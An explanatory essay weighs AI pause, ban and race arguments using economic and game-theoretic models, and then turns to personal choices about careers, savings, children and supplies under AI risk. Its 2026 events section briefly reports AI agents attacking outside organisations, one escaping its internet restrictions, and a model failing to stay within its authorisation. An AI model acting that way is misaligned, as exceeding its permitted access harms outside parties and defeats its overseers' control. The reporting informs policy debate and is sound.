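Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration covering advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They think any superintelligence would kill everyone, so a ban that exempted one country would protect nobody. A ban on only large computing centres would fail once better algorithms made small ones sufficient. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to manage its arrival. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban.

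Supporters of a coordinated slowdown include the signatories of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei, who published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. They want to give safety research time to catch up, but rivals may overtake a company that slows down alone. Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

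Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would require ever more surveillance, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could expose every user, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of disputed forecasts.

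The Trump administration wants to continue at full speed. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Marc Andreessen gave two reasons against slowing down in 2023. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI, and he regards deaths that faster progress could have prevented as a form of murder. The second argument would apply even if there were no rivals.

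### The lives lost while cures are delayed

Bostrom, whose 2014 book persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence, argues that developing it is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He considers only people now alive and asks when they should want superintelligence launched.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

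(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, to make 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. A delay can be better than either if safety research reduces the danger in the meantime. In a slightly simplified form of Bostrom's model, another year of waiting is worthwhile if

p × s > (1 − p) × m,

where p is the present risk, s the share of it that a year's research removes, and m the share of people who die each year. Bostrom sets m at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. At a risk of 50%, a year's delay lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and costs only 1.25, so waiting is clearly better. At 5%, the gain is half a point and the cost about 2.4, so people should launch at once. At 20%, the two sides are equal. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,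 which also count the years people live before the launch, give best delays of 9.4 years, none and eight months for these three cases.

The result depends heavily on m, the annual death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's 2.5% is about three times as high because he spreads deaths evenly over time, although most living people are young enough to have decades left. With m at 0.8%, someone facing a 20% risk should wait until it has fallen to about 7%. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, that would take most of a decade instead of eight months. His case for haste is therefore much weaker than it appears from his tables, even if only living people count.

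In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system that is ready to launch quickly, then pause for between a few months and a few years before launching it. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have such a system, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. If safety tests are informative, he thinks developers should base the length of the pause on the results.

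He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or, if the rules exempt national security, to the armed forces. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends.

Other researchers objected strongly to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that, besides extra years for themselves, living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another commenter thought that a near-miss in alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death. Others asked why Bostrom had given so little attention to longevity medicine, which might deliver much of the benefit without superintelligence. Bostrom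 agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. He also said that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse the view that only living people's interests count. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent".

### The assumptions that decide the answer

Charles Jones had studied a similar choice before he estimated how much countries should spend on safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has some chance of ending the world in each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

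d × v ≤ g,

where d is the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth rate, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, v is about 6. If d is 1%, another year of use costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and brings 10%, so it is worth having. If d is 2%, the cost is 12%, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risks to show how much depends on a difference that nobody can measure.

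At the lower risk, the answer depends on how much satisfaction people get from further wealth. As they get richer, the value they place on a year of life, v, rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If each doubling of income brings as much satisfaction as the last, that takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off more quickly, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

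The same paper gives limits for a single, immediate risk, a question Jones returned to in his slides. These limits can be compared with Bostrom's.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Highest risk worth taking | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 97% | Bostrom |
| 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% | Bostrom |
| 10% growth, with each doubling of income worth about as much as the last | 35% | Jones |
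| 10% growth, with satisfaction levelling off | 4.9% | Jones |
| Unlimited income at once, with satisfaction levelling off | 7.1% | Jones |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, with satisfaction levelling off | 29% | Jones |

The limit on acceptable risk is barely higher with unlimited wealth than with 10% growth, but better health raises it sixfold. The argument for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical advances.

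Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the extinction risk that Jones finds acceptable. If AI makes income unlimited, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves death rates, it rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But that result compares using AI with never using it. If later generations could have the same medicine after a 20-year delay, they would lose very little by waiting, whereas they would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, for someone who counts future people equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk.

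A delay is useful only if people learn something during it. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety research achieves nothing, people should launch at once even if the risk is 95%, but should never launch if it is 99%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a pause is harmful if research stalls, because the systems already in use remain dangerous. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the possibility that a pause improves safety, and its corrected version of August 2025 finds that pausing is best in some cases. OpenAI's repair of its long-task model in July suggests that research on real faults makes progress, at least on faults people have noticed. The evidence therefore supports a pause of months or a few years, with a definite research programme, much more strongly than an indefinite halt or no pause.

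### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers often accept that slowing down would be safer but say that a less careful rival would take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses this as a game between two countries, and the same analysis works equally well for two companies. Each side values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and can expect half the control if both race or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing reduces a side's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

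| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Developer races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred 2.5. The ten firms ended up in the same situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma when there are two players. The "someone else will" argument is about the right-hand column, where the rival races and this developer gets 1.0 by racing but only 0.6 by standing aside.

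Gan chose the values for illustration, and the result depends on them. Suppose each developer valued survival at 4 and control at 1. If the rival paused, pausing would then be worth 3.85 and racing 3.2. If the rival raced, pausing would be worth 3.0 and racing 1.9. A developer with those values should pause even if nobody else does. The race is a trap only for people who care a lot about winning, or who think a victory for the other side would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

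A careful developer may argue that it would use control of advanced AI better than its rival, or that its presence at the frontier improves everybody's standards. But it also adds to the pressure on other developers to hurry. If a careless company working alone posed a 30% risk of immense harm, and competition from a careful company made it rush, raising the total risk to 40%, the careful company would have done harm by joining in. A company that claims its participation makes the world safer therefore needs evidence beyond its good intentions.

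A leader may also have more room to slow down than it thinks. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27%. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the danger ends when the first country completes the transition. Gan also finds that some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, could increase the global danger by slowing the leader late, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

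### When an agreement would hold

An agreement changes the result if cheating stops paying. In Gan's game, a developer that races in secret gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If its rival discovers the cheating and restarts, both are back in the race and get 1.0. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

which is no better than keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. They do need to be quick, because a discovery is useless once the cheat has overtaken, and the rival must be willing to restart. Monitoring must also cost each side less than it gains from the agreement. Even then, both sides might still race if each expected the other to.

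A pause gets harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing while the AI systems stay the same, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months at the start. The faster the follower can catch up, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

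These dates aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real costs or how much governments value control. But they do show a difficulty with the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. A five-year pause would probably need cheaper inspection than Gan assumes, limits on new chips, or safety research that both countries could verify and that made the agreement more valuable to them.

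### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic acted on the race argument in February, when it revised its policy to drop a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to pause even without such a lead, while a rival raced, which is the worst outcome in Gan's table.

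Companies briefly paused some work after their agents attacked outside organisations. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI halted all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

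OpenAI gave up a product launch without any agreement from its rivals to do the same. That counts against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model in the same week. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It sets no limit on the pace of development, so it does little to change the incentive to race. Good auditors could, however, one day provide some of the monitoring that an agreement to slow development would need. Four days before the signing, the United States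 had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". California took OpenAI to court in November over its runaway agents. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, was due to require developers to register from November and to take full effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union, by contrast, postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. These measures concern safety practices, reporting and liability, and none of them obliges a developer to slow down.

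### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics oppose a campaign to slow AI because they think it diverts attention from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. In the editorial that Price criticised, the editors of *Nature* called warnings of extinction "not constructive". If the critics are right, these warnings do harm even when the people who give them are sincere.

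*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated a range of risks.

The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase could easily be chance after correcting for the number of tests. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

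One result came close to supporting the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, the difference disappeared.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time for hearings, or foundations, which have limited money. Legislation gives some indication of politicians' priorities. Druzin and colleagues observe that existing AI rules mostly deal with matters such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and leave out extinction. There is no sign in these laws that the warnings have crowded out other concerns.

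Campaigners may have a different reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their finding is about persuasion, and an unpersuasive argument may still be correct. Policies for present harms and extinction risks also overlap. A rule that lets outsiders examine a model before release could reveal whether it tends to encourage suicide or break out of its test environment.

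### Measures that make sense at high and low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. Examples include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also favour measures such as releasing models openly, but treat these separately because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Proposals from people who are more worried about AI can also be judged by whether they would help however AI turns out.

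| Measure | If the risk is around 0.1% | If the risk is 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside evaluators | Cheap, and useful against ordinary faults | Valuable as early warning |
| Better defences against epidemics and computer attacks | Worth having without AI | Valuable against deliberate harm, much less so against a superintelligence |
| Tested methods for inspecting chips and data centres | A modest cost, perhaps for nothing | Necessary for any agreement between rivals |
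| A pause when tests reveal dangerous behaviour | Short and seldom needed | Time to find and repair the fault |
| Open release of the most capable models | More competition and better defences | Nobody can recall them |
| A worldwide ban lasting decades | A very large loss for little safety | Worthwhile only if it can be enforced and buys much more safety than a shorter pause |

The first four do fairly well in both columns. A pause triggered by test results also partly addresses Bostrom's worry about stopping too early, since developers would stop when they had a real fault to study. To work, it needs a test that the developer can't quietly redefine and someone outside the company to decide when training may resume, both of which the 2026 pauses lacked.

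Inspection is the measure most likely to come too late, because governments can't improvise it during a crisis. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn military or commercial secrets, a risk that Gan's figures don't include. States have often refused arms control because of this risk. The United States and China could begin with joint trials at a few civilian data centres, to find out how little an inspector needs to see.

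## What individuals should change in work, savings and family life

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage of training from which a model gets most of its abilities. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic tests the company's alignment methods by trying to defeat them, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. But Hubinger kept his job, although his view of the danger was similar to Coxon's.

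### Leaving, staying and joining

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to happen because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his more personal reason for quitting: "I thought I can't be part of this anymore."

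One resignation does very little to slow AI down. If Anthropic replaced Coxon with somebody nine-tenths as good, it would lose a tenth of his work, about five weeks' worth a year. His departure probably mattered much more as publicity, as his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Few people who resign can expect nearly that much attention. Several people resigning together could do more harm to a company's plans than one, because experienced researchers are scarce.

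Hubinger's position is different because his job is to find faults. If he left, his successor might be less worried, and outsiders can't easily study models that Anthropic hasn't released. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, went further and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the same week. He warned, according to Axios, that without more robust alignment, people who build superintelligence will "permanently lose control of it". Coxon said colleagues at Anthropic described the next year or two as "crunch time". If they are right, worried people inside a company can do the most good during this period, and people who make its models more capable can do the most harm.

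Safety staff at AI companies can also do harm, because their work makes the companies' products easier to sell and their presence reassures customers and politicians. They therefore have a good reason to stay if they can delay a release or publish an unwelcome result, but a weak one if they spend years making models more capable in the hope of having influence later.

None of this answers the objection that some work is wrong to do even if somebody else would do it. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences count, George should accept, but Williams thought this ignored how much it matters to George that he would be doing the work himself. The example fits Coxon better than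 Hubinger, since Coxon's job was to build what he feared.

People can also work on the problem outside AI companies. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) quotes his view that the companies are stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", in which even a responsible one has to hurry. Hiring better people can't remove that pressure, so somebody who agrees with Adler has a reason to work on laws, inspection or treaties instead. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from his degree at Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to go back. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe, and he thought most jobs would disappear within two decades. A gap year was a sensible way to act on that belief, because he could still return if he was wrong.

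### Whether people who keep building mean what they say

Many people who read Coxon's post asked why anyone who believed this would go on building AI. Coxon answered that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. Someone can sincerely believe that and keep working, so staying is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of employees who truly fear extinction stay in their jobs, as do 95% of those who only say they fear it. An observer who starts out 50% confident that an employee is sincere should lower that only to 46% if he stays, but raise it to 80% if he leaves.

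Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity when it costs the person money. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, though he still has shares in OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits him for this but complains that he offered no documents and no examples of negligence. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

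Someone who earns a fortune by staying at an AI company has a strong motive to find the arguments for staying persuasive, and may do so in good faith. One precaution is to write down in advance what would make her resign, such as a release that went ahead over the safety team's objections, and to show the list to a friend outside the company. Another problem, which the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz raised in an interview with The Irish Times, is that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Axios compares the situation to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. She might be right to stay at Boeing and work on the fault, but selling tickets would be much harder to defend.

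### Reducing a risk and adapting to it

Hubinger's research and Coxon's post were both attempts to make a catastrophe less likely. Other responses, such as saving more money or storing food, don't affect how likely it is, only how well a person would live before or after it, or if it never came.

The reasons for the two kinds of act are very different. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a woman's career would remove a millionth of that risk. Her career lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which on average saves 800 of the eight billion people now alive. Her own risk of death also falls by 1 in 10 million. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, so that reduction is worth one dollar to her. She has an excellent reason to take the job if she cares about strangers, but almost none if she cares only about herself. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, the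 same career would save eight lives, which is still a lot, but she might save more as a doctor or by working on some other danger.

A pension benefits the person who pays into it only if she lives to draw it and still needs money. A belief that extinction is likely can therefore be a reason to save less, as well as a strong reason to change jobs.

### Saving for a retirement that may not come

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their fears had affected their finances. The Indian newspaper Mint summarises the answers.

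| Expert | Estimate | What he does about retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Keeps saving |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Keeps planning for it |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Doesn't contribute |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Doesn't plan for it |
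| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | Thinks a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Hasn't changed his plans |

The two men with the highest estimates are still preparing for old age, so the size of the estimate can't be the whole explanation. A simple model helps show what else matters.

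Suppose a person's life has two periods, now and later. She has wealth W, she spends c of it now, and she survives to spend the rest with probability s. Suppose also that each doubling of her spending brings the same extra satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility. She chooses c to make

ln(c) + s × ln(W − c)

as large as possible. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from later to now would gain her as much as it lost, so 1/c = s/(W − c). This gives

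c = W / (1 + s),

and she saves the rest. With this kind of utility, the interest rate makes no difference to how much she saves.

| Risk of dying before the later period | Spent now | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 9% |

A 10% risk of extinction from AI barely changes how much a 30-year-old American should save. She already has roughly a one in six chance of dying before 67, and financial advisers don't tell people her age to give up on pensions. Adding the AI risk lowers the share she saves from about 45% to 43%. A 50% risk would be a reason to save a third less.

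Yampolskiy reasons that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. In the model, a 0.1% chance of survival justifies saving only 0.1% of one's wealth. But his estimate covers a century. If the danger were spread evenly over the century, he would have a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years, which would justify saving 20%. He may also give up little by saving. Imera, a newspaper on the Greek island of Zakynthos, reports that he is comfortable enough to make the largest pension contributions he can, and that he refuses to invest directly in companies developing advanced AI.

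Soares told the chief executive of *The Atlantic* in October that he had contributed nothing to his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for a decade. He added that he does everything he can to prevent extinction and doesn't think it inevitable (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). The model doesn't support saving nothing at a 50% risk, though he may save in other ways, or may prefer to use his money now while he thinks it can still help. Someone who skipped contributions of $10,000 a year for ten years, and would have earned 5% on them, would now be about $126,000 short. A commenter on Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, points out that a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, with a whole life ahead.

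### Job loss, abundance and other things the model leaves out

The largest omission is income from work. Suppose the person has $100,000 now and expects to earn $60,000 in the later period. Writing y for those later wages, she saves

(s × W − y) / (1 + s),

or $20,000 if she is sure to survive. Now suppose she learns that AI will take her job, so that y is zero, and that there is a 15% chance it will kill her. She should save about $46,000, more than twice as much. In this example, she would need to put the risk of extinction above 75% before it outweighed the loss of her wages.

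Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish account of the interviews, reports that Gleave fears he won't be able to support himself by working. He has bought shares in chipmakers and in companies that rent out computing power, and keeps about half his investments in broad global funds. He reasons that if AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money but have years of wages to make up for it. The shares therefore pay best when he would most need the money. Buying them probably does little to speed AI up, because the money for existing shares goes to their previous owner, not the company.

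*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds another motive for saving. In its model, income moves from workers to the people who control AI systems, and a household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when they arrive. Anyone who expects this has a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

Elon Musk advises against saving for retirement because he expects AI to bring such abundance that nobody will need it. Savings would then be as useless to a saver as they would be after extinction, so s in the model should be the chance that she is alive and money still matters. If she gives extinction 10% and abundance 30%, s is 60% and she should save 37.5% of her wealth, three-quarters of the normal amount. An online post, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a similar rule of saving a fixed fraction of what one would save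 in a normal world. But Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, warns that a richer society may not share its wealth with everyone, and anyone left out would need savings more than ever.

Access to the money also matters. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't paying into his 401(k) because he wanted to be able to reach his savings in a disaster. Mowshowitz still plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind. For most people, the sensible change is small, such as keeping more savings accessible and planning for a longer period without wages.

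### What interest rates show about investors' beliefs

If everybody expected extinction soon, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to work out what investors believe. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

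r = ρ + g / σ,

where ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, g is 1% and σ is 1, the rate is 2%, not far from its level in rich countries in 2023. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year and would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%. Soares's 50% is about 7% a year and would raise it to about 9%. In January 2023, when long-term real rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in *AGI and the EMH* that either advanced AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes of rapid growth had not shown up in interest rates when Mercatus Center recorded *Basil Halperin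 on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) on 31 March.

Newer evidence makes the picture less clear. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them. The falls came mainly after releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

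The simplest explanation is that investors came to expect slower growth, or lowered their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless wealth) by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But there are other explanations. AI may enrich people who save much of what they earn, and they may put some of it into bonds. It may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The bond investor PIMCO attributes about half of the fall to investors demanding less extra return for holding long-term bonds. Andrews and Farboodi can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

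Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect what Soares expects. They don't rule out Hubinger's 10%, because an effect of one percentage point could easily be masked by the other things that move rates. The method also relies on people saving less when they fear extinction, which Yampolskiy and Mowshowitz don't do. An investor who is sure of extinction has little reason to trade on that belief, since she can profit only if prices move early enough for her to spend the money.

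### Children

Krueger has chosen not to have children and has turned down lucrative jobs in AI. When Adler left OpenAI, he wondered where he would raise a future family and whether humanity would last that long. Hubinger thinks there is a 10% risk over the next decade. If he is right, a child born now has a 90% chance of reaching the age of ten, considering only the risk from AI. Around 1900, roughly one American child in five died before the age of five, and most parents presumably thought those children's lives worth having. They had less choice about having children than parents have now, so the comparison shows only that a serious risk of early death needn't settle the question.

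Couples who put off having children until there is better evidence about AI risk much more at 40 than at 28, because at 40 they may lose the chance. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz argues that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is likely and fairly near. That seems right for people who wanted children anyway. A person who expects to devote all her time to preventing a catastrophe may decide differently, but because of the work rather than the risk.

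Parents also make bets for their children. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for college, because they didn't expect their children to go, and were taking an expensive extra holiday. If they are wrong, much of the burden will fall on their children. Parents who share the couple's doubts could save the same money without committing it to education.

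### Food, water and shelters

On 26 November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a letter to his family and friends, advising them to keep two weeks of food and water, and some cash in case online banking failed. He fears that AI could cause a crisis worse than Covid-19 in 2027, according to the Romanian report *Un cercetător avertizează că 2027 ar putea aduce o criză mai gravă* (a1.ro).

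This is also good advice for people who doubt his forecast. Suppose the supplies cost $300 and last five years, and a household would pay $10,000 to avoid two weeks without food and water. The supplies are worth buying if the chance of needing them in those five years is above 3%, from any cause, including storms, earthquakes and cyberattacks. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough for 72 hours in case of emergencies such as wars, floods and cyberattacks. The probability of extinction doesn't affect the calculation, because the supplies wouldn't help if everyone died. Someone who raised her estimate of extinction from 1% to 50%, but still thought a long power cut unlikely, would have no new reason to buy supplies.

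A more elaborate case comes from a Business Insider interview of 2025, which the Greek news site in.gr summarises. A researcher using the name Henry gave AI a 50% chance of becoming an existential threat in the coming years. He was preparing a tent with filtered air, and food for three years, for less than $10,000 in all. It might save him from an engineered disease, though not from a superintelligence that wanted the land he was living on. Henry also gave a third of his income to organisations that study the risks of AI. He would need a belief in a particular kind of survivable disaster to justify the tent, while the donations make sense if the organisations can lower the risk at all. (If thousands of people had such shelters, they would also make extinction by disease harder, but one tent does almost nothing for anybody else.)

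### Political action and worry

Most people can't do alignment research, and Forlini complains that Coxon's post gave them nothing else to do. A friend who reports on the arts had asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", and she found no answer in the post. Her complaint is a little unfair, since Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities, but he addressed his appeal mainly to researchers. Others responded to his post by urging the public to call their legislators.

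Writing to a politician about AI is reasonable, since a letter takes an hour and doesn't require giving up a career or a pension. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, and that most Americans don't want AI to continue as it is going. A letter that asks for one thing, such as independent testing before release, is easier to act on than one that reports a fear of extinction. It can also help even if the writer greatly overestimates the danger.

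Véliz thinks that attention to frightening forecasts can increase the risk, because frightened people become paralysed or hand power to anyone who promises safety. An informal pilot study by Wilson offers weak evidence against paralysis. After a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But supporting a law in a survey takes much less effort than campaigning for one. The study also doesn't address her fear that people will hand over power, because frightened people may support bad laws as readily as good ones.

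Worry is useful when it leads people to write a letter, change jobs or move some savings. Worrying more after that does not make a catastrophe less likely, and it spoils years that, by most estimates, they will probably live through. People who follow every new forecast could decide what to change, then leave the matter alone for a year unless something happens that would alter one of those decisions.
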